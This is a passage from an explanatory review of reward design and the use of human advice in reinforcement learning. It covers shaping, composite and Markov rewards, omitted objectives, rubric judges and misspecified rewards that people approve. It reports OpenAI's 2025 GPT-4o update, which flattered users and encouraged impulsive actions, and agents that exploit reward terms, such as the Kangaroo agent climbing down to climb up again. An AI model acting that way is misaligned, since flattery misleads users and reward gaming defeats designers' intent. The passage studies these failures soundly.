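However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how many episodes ξ took to reach zero to suit the advice. On the small grid, it took 5 episodes for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one. Someone who already knew which advisor was bad would have little need for the protection. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the similar criticism that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

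### What the guarantee costs the advisor

If advice is added as a reward term that can't change the best policy, bad advice can't make a worse policy optimal. For the same reason, the term can't encode an advisor's different idea of success.

In the earlier example of the robot with two exits, now with both final potentials correctly set to zero, suppose the advisor wants the robot to use the exit worth 5, perhaps because the one worth 6 opens onto a busy road that R ignores. If the advice takes the form of a potential, the return is 7.5 for the advisor's exit and 8.4 for the road exit. Multiplying the potential by 100 raises these to 304.5 and 305.4. The road exit stays 0.9 ahead however much the potential is scaled.

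A plain bonus can change which exit the robot takes. With a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the advisor's exit, leaving that way has a return of 5.9, compared with 5.4 for the road. This works only for bonuses between about 0.32 and 0.57. Below that range the robot still leaves by the road, and above it the robot starts stepping back and forth.

Potential-based shaping does not change the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, so if R ranks a pair of trajectories in the wrong order, potential-based advice will never correct it.

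How advice should be added to the reward depends on whether it is about means or ends. "The left corridor is usually quicker" is about means. If the task reward R already covers everything that matters, adding this tip as a potential-based shaping term lets the agent benefit from it and drop it if the corridor turns out to be slow. "Keep away from the stool" may be about ends, in which case it belongs in the task reward, with a weight that sets how much it counts against the other objectives. One way to find out is to ask the advisor whether they would be pleased if the agent found a faster route that ignored the advice.

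Advisors often don't know which kind of advice they are giving, and a designer may prefer a potential simply because mistakes do less harm. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scale, which would help a designer who is guessing at the numbers.

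Neither form suits an advisor who needs to stop a dangerous action, because reward arrives after the action. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) lets the advisor steer the agent's actions instead. Like Advise, the method multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the advisor's. The advisor can take control by giving one action a probability of 1. A probability of 0.99 is only a suggestion, so if the advisor suggests a poor action, the agent can ignore the advice once it has learned to give that action a probability of 0.

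One experiment, set in a building of five rooms, compared steering the agent with advice to adding the advice to the reward, as 0 for a correct choice and −5 for a wrong one. With about 1,000 comments spread over 1,000 episodes, steering raised returns early in training, while the extra reward had no clear effect until near the end. In another test, 700 instructions eventually led to slightly better results than 10,000 punishments. The advisor was a program that knew the best route, so these results are weak evidence of how much effort a person would save.

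Plisnier and colleagues didn't make their extra reward potential-based. Doing so would have required a model of the person's reward function, "which might alter it". A designer who wants the guarantee would therefore have to add another step that could change the meaning of the advice.

### Showing the advisor what the agent dropped

When an agent succeeds, its advisor may assume that it did so by following the advice. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, looked for a way to check this. They used a simulated humanoid whose task reward favours walking. The advisor picks the preferred posture from pairs of pictures in a knockout tournament. The results form a preference tree, in which each posture appears once, above the postures it beat.

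The method turns positions in the tree into an advice reward F and trains the agent on

R(s) + z(s)F(s)

where z is a weight for each state that the learner adjusts to improve the task reward. This can make bad advice harmless by a different route from potential-based shaping, although Bahrpeyma notes that the weighting method comes with no proof that the best policy stays the same. To see what has become of the advice, the program replays the tournament with the same opening pairs and lets the agent's combined reward pick the winners. The advisor can then compare the two trees.

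Verma and colleagues tried good and bad advice. The good advice matched the task reward exactly, and the agent's tree was the same as the advisor's. The bad advice was a preference for standing upright. The agent's tree showed that it preferred bent postures, but its final return was close to the best possible, so an advisor looking only at the score might have believed that it had learned to value standing upright.

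"Bad" here means only that the advice conflicted with the task reward. The advisor may have had a sound reason for wanting an upright robot, such as less wear on its joints. In that case the tree reveals a fault in R, and the agent was wrong to drop the advice.

All 20 participants in a study recognised that the two trees expressed different preferences. The researchers then explained that one tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the other favoured a bent one, and 85% agreed. Because the question contained the answer, this is weak evidence that people could work out for themselves what the agent had changed. The researchers also didn't report whether people can recognise when two trees express the same preferences.

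The trees are also limited because they compare rewards for single postures, and an agent may pass through a low-ranked posture to reach a high-ranked one. An advisor who cares about how the robot walks would still need to watch it walk.

### A sensible rule that backfired

A designer can also add advice to the agent's estimates of future return without changing the reward. This can fail in the same way as a badly chosen bonus. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her young. They removed the enemies and gave the agent one piece of advice, which was to go up whenever it was on a ladder.

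The advice was applied by raising the agent's estimate of the value of going up while on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again. Estimates spread to neighbouring states during learning, so an inflated value on the ladder makes getting back onto it attractive. Potential-based shaping also amounts to changing the estimates, but only at the start, and experience then corrects them, whereas here the inflation seems to have lasted.

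Golivand and colleagues measured how many rules from a reference list the finished policy followed. GPT-5 wrote the list, so the score reflects a language model's rules for good play, not an advisor's.

| Kind of help | Rules followed, no enemies | Rules followed, with a monkey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Reward shaping | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Advice given beforehand | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
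| Reward shaping and advice given beforehand | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Advice on request, action only | not tested | 3 of 4 |
| Advice on request, action and reason | not tested | 4 of 4 |

In the easy version, the agent's score dropped only when the researchers combined the advice with reward shaping. The agent got a full score by itself and with advice alone, even though Golivand and colleagues blame the inflated estimates for the loop. Either the loop didn't appear in the scored runs, or checking rules one by one can miss it, because an agent that climbs down and up again still spends much of its time going up ladders.

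Advice worked much better in the lower rows, where the agent asked for help up to three times, in the states where it was least certain. The expert named an action and, in the last row, also gave the facts that made it right. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the advice to surface came with the reason that oxygen was low, so the agent could apply it regardless of where the divers were. The share of rules followed in that game rose from 21% without advice to 44% with recommended actions alone and 75% with reasons as well. The agent followed the advice only some of the time, so it could still discover that a recommendation was poor.

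The kangaroo's rule was reasonable for an agent already climbing up a ladder. But the advisor had left out the purpose, which was to reach the top, and the rule did not stop the agent from coming back down.

### Shaping that changes during training

Some methods revise the shaping term as the agent learns, for example when its estimates of future return improve. Bahrpeyma's review sets out when the guarantee survives. For a potential over states, each step must use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches:

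F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms then cancel as before.

Fading out the advice by multiplying F by a falling weight breaks this. Suppose the weight is 1 on the robot's first step and 0.5 on the next. Stepping closer earns 1.1 and stepping back loses only about 0.4 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.7, while standing still for two steps earns only 0.2. The weight has to go inside the potential, as γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s), for the two behaviours to earn the same.

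Deep reinforcement learning adds another problem, because agents usually store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential for the state the agent reached but keeps the old one for the state it left, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum. Updating both fixes this, but the rewards then change whenever the potential does, and the theory doesn't cover how well an agent learns from changing rewards. Bahrpeyma also reports experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well neural-network agents learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

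Some newer methods allow shaping terms that aren't potentials. Forbes and colleagues developed several in 2024 and 2025 for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for exploring. One subtracts every bonus back out by the end of the episode. Another uses the agent's own estimates to adjust a bonus when it would make a worse action look best. If the bonus came from an advisor instead, both methods would correct for any lasting influence it had on the best policy.

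Bahrpeyma's review tabulates 21 methods that add a changing term to the task reward. The methods proved to preserve the best policy exactly all adapt this term to the agent's experience. None of the methods that choose the term by measuring how well the agent performs has such a proof, but the review didn't select papers systematically, and nothing shows that such a method couldn't have one.

None of the 21 bases its changes on feedback that a person gives during training. In the methods Bahrpeyma reviews, such feedback either replaces the task reward, as in RLHF, or acts directly on the agent's policy, as in COACH. When feedback replaces the reward, the advisor can redefine success, but no separate task reward remains to limit the damage from bad advice.

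## Can a weighted sum of terms hold an advisor's trade-offs?

Shaping terms help an agent learn, and ideally they leave its goal alone. In many reward functions, however, every term states part of the goal. An advisor may want a delivery car to be fast, safe and cheap to run. To turn this into one number, designers usually write a composite reward, which has a term for each aim and a weight for each term:

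R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

Adding goals together works better than averaging behaviours. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat with two possible goals: to get a large cheese and a small blue one, or to get the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the routes for the two goals, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but if it adds the goals together before planning a route, it can collect all three.

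The weights determine how much of one term makes up for a loss in another. With a weight of 3 on safety and 1 on speed, a point of safety is always worth three points of speed, however safe the car already is. But many people would give up a lot of speed to make a dangerous car acceptable, and hardly any to make a safe car safer.

### A choice that no weights can explain

Suppose a car can drive in three ways, and the advisor wants the balanced one. The weight on speed is w and the weight on safety is 1 − w.

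| Driving style | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

The weighted sums for reckless and timid driving add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced style therefore loses whatever the weights are. If it scored 6 on both counts, it would win with equal weights, because the extremes would each get only 5. A designer could find weights that work for one car but fail for a slightly worse one.

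One fix is to add a threshold. If the designer rewards speed and subtracts 20 whenever safety is below 3, the three styles score −10, 4 and 0. Another is to use the lower of the speed and safety scores as the reward, which gives 0, 4 and 0. Both are still weighted sums, but they contain a term the original lacked. With the threshold, the advisor has to decide how much safety is enough, and the agent earns no extra reward for being safer than that.

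The choice of term matters more when chance affects how the car drives. A car that is reckless on half its drives and timid on the others averages 5 for both speed and safety. That looks better than the balanced style, but an advisor who wants every drive to be balanced would still prefer the balanced style. Both new terms rank the balanced style higher, as long as the designer calculates them for each drive and not from the averages.

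Even a single term can obscure a trade-off. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the proportion of the route it completes. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both complete 50% of the route on average, so the term scores them equally, but the researchers would prefer the second service for their own commutes. Adding a bonus for arriving would give the second service the higher score.

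### What a step-by-step reward can express

To apply the threshold, the reward function needs the safety score for the whole drive, but most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each of these three types, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

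One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A smaller example makes the reason easier to see. An agent visits two rooms in turn and presses either a red or a blue button in each, and the advisor wants one of each colour. If r and b are the rewards for red and blue, then

(r₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + r₂) = (r₁ + r₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

The left side adds up the two acceptable trajectories and the right side the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable trajectories can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The household robot that had to alternate between apples and eggs faced the same problem.

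Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their goals at random, so these results don't measure how often an advisor's task would be impossible to express.

If the environment is known, an algorithm can determine whether any reward function scores the acceptable policies above the others. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies higher scores. But a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments and still have none that works in both.

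### Adding memory

The usual reply is to give the agent a richer state. If the state in the second room records which button was pressed first, the reward can be 1 for pressing the other colour. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a violation of their condition about putting the same step before two possible futures. In the button task, pressing red first makes blue the better choice, and pressing blue first makes red better, so no discount can satisfy the condition. With the richer state, the two possible futures after pressing red are different from the two after pressing blue.

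Bowling and colleagues also reject some of the counterexamples. In one, from Abel and colleagues, the advisor cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state always produce the same outcomes, so Bowling and colleagues consider them equally good.

A reward machine is a compact way to add the memory: a small program that moves between a few internal states as events happen and gives rewards along the way. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market. The machine's state records which metal the agent found, and the reward on arrival is 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum.

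Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose memory has to include past rewards must keep receiving rewards after training ends. For example, a car that becomes more careful after a run of unsafe drives needs someone or something to keep scoring its safety. They suggest training a model to supply the scores, but any errors in that model would then affect the car's decisions on the road.

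### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three kinds of task that people often want.

The first kind combines several objectives. Suppose a rule ranks policies by their average scores on each objective. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward function can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the objectives can too. Except in special cases, this excludes rules such as "make the worst score as high as possible", "put safety first and use speed only to break ties" and "go as fast as you can while keeping average safety above a minimum".

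Memory doesn't help with the last of these rules. Suppose the advisor requires an average safety of at least 4. Balanced driving meets this requirement and reckless driving does not, so the advisor prefers balanced driving. Now let the car drive timidly on every other trip:

| Mixture | Average speed | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Half balanced, half timid | 2 | 7 |
| Half reckless, half timid | 5 | 5 |

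Both mixtures are safe enough, and the one with reckless driving is faster, so the advisor's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can break the condition about mixing two gambles with the same third one. Remembering more about each drive doesn't help, because the requirement applies to the average over many drives. The designer could instead require a safety score of 4 on every drive, but that would be a stricter task.

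The second kind of task involves caution about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a certain return of 5 with a gamble that has a 50% chance of returning 11 and otherwise returns nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists often model this by making each extra unit count for less, for example by taking square roots. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.2 and the gamble 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.7.

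A Markov reward can't in general represent an advisor who values the square root of the agent's total, because the value of each step depends on the total so far. If the agent has already earned 4, earning another 5 raises the square root from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. If it has earned nothing, the same 5 is a gain of about 2.2. A Markov reward could account for this if the state recorded the total.

Designers can still make an agent careful about a particular outcome. In the first section's driving example, they only had to raise the penalty for a crash.

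The third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to return. In a building whose layout the designer knows, a reward function can penalise every room from which there is no way back. But if someone changes a lock, the list of rooms is out of date. Skalse and Abate proved that if a task really depends on such possibilities, no ordinary reward function can express it in every environment.

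All these results set a demanding standard: the reward function must rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, some Markov reward can make any policy with one fixed action per state the best. But the designer would have to know that policy already. Skalse and Abate also defend the stricter standard, arguing that agents rarely find the best policy in complex tasks, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

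### What happens to an aim that has no term?

Leaving an aim out of a weighted sum gives it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effect of such omissions when the aims compete for limited resources. In its example, a recommendation system affects four things that its designers value equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

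The table follows such a system from an illustrative starting point.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first because revenue and engagement started low. It then falls while the rewarded total keeps rising. Designers who checked the system early would conclude that the reward function was working.

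Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted aim ends up at its minimum. While any of an omitted aim remains, the agent can give up a little more of it and use the resources for something that earns reward. Under further conditions, the true total eventually falls below any given level, whichever aims the designers left out. In the table, however, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero.

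The proof assumes that the advisor always wants more of everything, that more of any one thing uses up resources, and that the agent pursues the same reward function to its limit. For the losses to be unlimited, at least one omitted aim must also be able to fall very low, and pushing any aim far enough must eventually become impossible or not worth the resources. These assumptions suit attention, money and time, but not everything a reward function might omit. For example, a car's reward function can ignore the radio's volume without harm, unless turning it down makes the car faster.

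In the same model, the designers can avoid the damage by keeping the omitted aims at their starting levels, though this is difficult when they can't list those aims. They can also change the reward function regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### Terms in published driving rewards

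Driving involves many aims, including progress, safety, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on learning to drive, ten of them in detail, and found several very short reward functions. One, from Isele and colleagues (2018) and shown in Knox's slides, has only three terms: −0.01 for each step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across a junction. It has no penalty for braking hard enough to frighten the passengers.

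Terms can also overlap. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part because the repair costs already include it.

Badly scaled terms are easy to miss because each looks sensible by itself. Two more examples from Knox's slides show the problem:

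- Min and colleagues (2019) give up to 1 per step for speed, 0.5 for overtaking and −10 for a collision. Ten steps at top speed therefore earn as much as a collision costs.
- Wang and colleagues (2020) give −50 for a collision and also −50 for running out of time. As far as these two terms are concerned, a car that is going to be late has nothing more to lose by crashing.

Another fault is to include terms that aren't aims. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function encouraged a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A trade-off between two real aims can be worthwhile, but an agent that scores better on a style term may drive worse with no real benefit in return.

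Eight of the research groups described how they designed their reward functions, and all eight adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. Weights chosen this way depend on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as the designers' priorities, so they are poor evidence of the trade-offs anyone would accept.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the cost of fuel or a passenger's time. But using this figure replaces the advisor's trade-offs with a government's. Some terms also remain hard to price, such as time in prison for breaking the law.

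### Choosing the terms before the weights

Shi and Knox turn this kind of advice into a procedure that people without expertise in reinforcement learning could follow. It has four steps.

First, the advisor lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until they reach one that matters for its own sake. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", while "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort".

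Second, the advisor chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip length in seconds for time and a satisfaction score for discomfort. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These are loose substitutes, since braking hard to avoid a child scores badly and slowly scraping a parked car scores well.

Third, an algorithm reduces the list using a diagram of causes and effects. Each measurement has a cost. A selection covers a measurement if it includes that measurement or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose harsh braking and rough roads are the only causes of discomfort in the diagram. Measuring braking costs 2, measuring road roughness costs 3, and surveying passengers about discomfort costs 10. The algorithm would choose braking and road roughness, for a total of 5. Measuring braking alone would miss discomfort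 caused by rough roads. Finding the lowest-cost selection that gives the required coverage is equivalent to a standard network flow problem, which computers can solve exactly and quickly.

Replacing effects with causes can undo part of the first step. After the advisor has worked back from "drive smoothly" to the passengers' comfort, the algorithm may return to penalising hard braking, even when the braking prevents a crash. Knox's own slides recommend rewarding outcomes instead of ways to achieve them. The substitution is safe only if the causes fully determine the effect and the reward function combines them correctly.

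Fourth, the procedure determines the weights by having the advisor choose between invented trajectories, as EARS does. Each question is meant to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half. With two terms, only the ratio of the weights matters, and it can be represented as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Ten questions that each halve the range would narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree. For a given precision, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

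Since each question divides the weights that are still possible, some weights always fit all the answers. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that the procedure can't notice a mistake or a preference that no weights fit. Suppose it asks the advisor from the earlier example to choose between reckless and balanced driving. The advisor picks balanced, which implies

4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁, so w₂ > 1.5w₁

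where w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on safety. With these weights, timid driving always scores higher than balanced driving. The procedure would treat that comparison as settled and never ask about it, although the advisor would have given the opposite answer. A few extra questions whose answers the procedure thinks it already knows would expose the problem.

Shi and Knox assume that a weighted sum is adequate, that its terms already include any curves or thresholds, and that someone can supply the causal diagram. They prove that their selection algorithm is correct and rely on known results for the number of questions, but they report no experiments with agents or people.

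### An extra reward signal in ChatGPT

Developers of language models also combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of releasing it.

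The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Giving a useful signal more weight can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the weights add up to 1, the flattering answer ranks higher once the ratings have more than about 29% of the weight, even if both signals' scores stay the same.

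OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the causes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI explains more clearly why nobody stopped the release. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, the standard test results were good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release tested specifically for sycophancy.

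### Do rubrics match expert judgement?

A more explicit kind of composite reward for language models is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

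where z is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't.

Rubrics make an advisor's priorities visible, but like other weighted sums, they trade one quality for another at a fixed rate. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor qualities. An answer with all ten minor qualities but no advice to call an ambulance scores 10, while an answer with that advice and four of the minor qualities scores 9. A doctor would probably treat the ambulance advice as a requirement, which calls for a threshold.

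Rubrics seem to bring judges closer to people's preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports better agreement on medical questions when the judge has a rubric than when it sees only the question and answers. Rubrics were also more accurate when the model that wrote them had a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance.

In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which looks at a search system, people compared 2,000 pairs of results and a judge model scored the same pairs.

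| Judge's instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Full rubric with equal weights | 79.0% |
| Rubric without detailed sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| Rubric without negative criteria | 72.8% |

Making all the weights equal changed the rubric's agreement with people's judgments by 0.3 percentage points, or about six pairs out of 2,000. Leaving out the criteria for faults lowered it by 6.5 points. In this system, at least, the choice of criteria mattered far more than their weights. The study doesn't describe these people as experts, and even the full rubric didn't match their judgments on about one pair in five.

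Rubrics written by models can differ a lot from those written by experts. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared the two on 542 prompts. Two existing rubric generators recovered only 25–44% of the experts' criteria, and 20–32% of the generators' own criteria matched an expert's. The study's own generator came closer after learning from examples, but further training by reinforcement learning replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. Two different rubrics can still rank answers the same way, so these figures don't measure how often the rubrics would produce wrong verdicts. But if a rubric omits the requirement to write in Spanish, a judge using it may well give a high score to an answer in English.

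The scores also depend partly on the judge's own interpretation. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Results improved when the researchers gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers the judges strongly disagreed on. This makes training more reliable, but if experts also disagree about those answers, the model learns nothing about the cases where an advisor's view would matter most.

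Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, question whether to add up scores for separate criteria, since two answers can meet quite different criteria and still get the same total. Their method borrows from the statistics of exams, where some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. It treats the pattern of criteria an answer meets as evidence of its overall quality, and gives more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Models trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average across four sets of tasks than those trained with a standard method.

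The method assumes that all the criteria are signs of one underlying quality. That may be reasonable for a science answer, where a correct result and sound reasoning tend to go together. It fits the driving example poorly, because more speed means less safety and the advisor has to decide how much of each to accept.

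## Why do people approve reward functions that lead to unwanted behaviour?

People sometimes approve a reward function that produces behaviour they don't want, even when a better one is available. They may have wrong beliefs about the world or the agent, so that the reward function would work in the situation they imagine but fails in the real one. Or they may understand the task well but wrongly predict what an agent will do to maximise the reward.

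These mistakes need different remedies. Someone who has mixed up two switches has to find out which is which, and thinking harder about the reward function won't help. If they know which switch is which but have chosen bad reward values, they could find the error by working out which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Wrong beliefs about the world

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal account of wrong beliefs using two models of the same task. The robot's model contains the actions the robot can actually take and their effects, and the human's model contains what the person believes about them. The robot can be any AI agent.

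The person has expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, with later visits discounted. Each expectation consists of a group of states, a comparison such as "equal to" or "more than", and a number. For example, "stay out of the nursery" becomes (nursery, =, 0) and "go to the kitchen" becomes (kitchen, >, 0). Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that many wishes can be translated into this form, not that people think in it.

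Two definitions follow:

- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in the human's model.
- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation there.

By these definitions, a misspecified reward function is always one that the person would approve. It may leave something out. For example, someone who believes that a robot can't jump has no reason to penalise jumping onto the table, and in their model the reward function works without that penalty.

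### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward function can satisfy the person in both models. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, after which it can't act. The right switch takes it to a safe end state and the left switch to an unsafe one. The person wants the robot to end up safe but believes that the left switch will take it to the safe state.

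Suppose that rewards depend on the robot's state and its action. Since the robot acts only once, the whole reward function consists of two numbers, r(left) and r(right). The person will approve it only if they expect the robot to press the left switch, which requires

r(left) ≥ r(right)

But then pressing left is also optimal for the real robot, and it leads to the unsafe state. Ruling that out would require r(right) to be larger than r(left), but the person would reject such a reward function because they think it leads to the unsafe state. So every reward function either fails in practice or looks wrong to the person. The robot can still meet the person's expectations, because in both models it can reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one.

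The proof depends on how the reward function is written. If rewards could depend on where the robot ends up, a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one would work in both models. This is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of actions. But the person would still have to think of every outcome that matters, including those they believe can't happen.

### Asking about the gaps

If the robot knows the human's model, it can use the approved reward function to narrow down what the person expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that the person correctly works out which policies are optimal in their own model. It then makes two inferences:

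- If any of those policies visits a state, the person can't object to that state. Only states that none of the policies visits might be forbidden.
- If any of those policies misses a state, the person can't require the robot to go there. Only states that all of the policies visit might be goals.

Suppose a person sends a robot across a building and doesn't know it could take a moving walkway. Every route they can imagine goes through the only corridor they know about, and none uses the walkway, so the corridor could be a goal and the walkway could be forbidden. We can't tell from the reward function whether the person would be delighted to see the robot take the walkway or would want to keep it free for patients.

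The robot next looks for a policy that visits all the possible goals and none of the possibly forbidden states. It does this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Let x(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, and let d(s), which can't be negative, measure how far the policy falls short there. The program minimises the sum of all d(s), subject to

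x(s) = d(s) for each possibly forbidden state

x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each possible goal

x(s) = start(s) + γ × (visits that lead into s) for every state

where ε is a small positive number and start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The last condition restricts the robot to movements that are possible in its own model. The paper prints 0 in place of ε, but every policy would meet that condition, since visits can't be negative.

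If the minimum is zero, the robot has a policy that meets every expectation the person might have, so it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, the states where d(s) is positive show where the possible expectations conflict. The robot asks whether it has to avoid or visit one of these states. If the person says yes, the expectation becomes a firm condition. If they say no, the robot drops it. The robot then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a suitable policy, when the firm conditions rule out every policy, or when it has no questions left.

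Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this approach on five kinds of grid world. In each kind, the human's model contained a mistake, such as a missing walkway or misplaced obstacles. They compared the approach with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Task | Questions asked | Minutes taken | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
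|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Puddles, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The new method violated no expectations, which its design guarantees if the answers are correct. Minimax-regret querying, an older method that also asks questions, solved no problems within the 30-minute limit.

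The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because it used a simplified version of the method. This version gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state. It left out the original method's statistical inference and couldn't ask questions. The results show that correct answers help, but they are weak evidence of how the full method would have done.

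The algorithm also had the human's exact model, and the answers to its questions came from the task's own list of goals and forbidden states. It would have neither advantage in practice. A real person who doesn't know about the walkway might not understand the question, or might answer it based on the same wrong beliefs. An extension in the paper's appendix allows for people who plan imperfectly, but it has to treat more states as possible goals or possibly forbidden, so it would probably need more questions.

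### When the person's beliefs are uncertain

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre. An assistant that sends them by metro gets them to the museum, but they may have wanted to see the city on the way.

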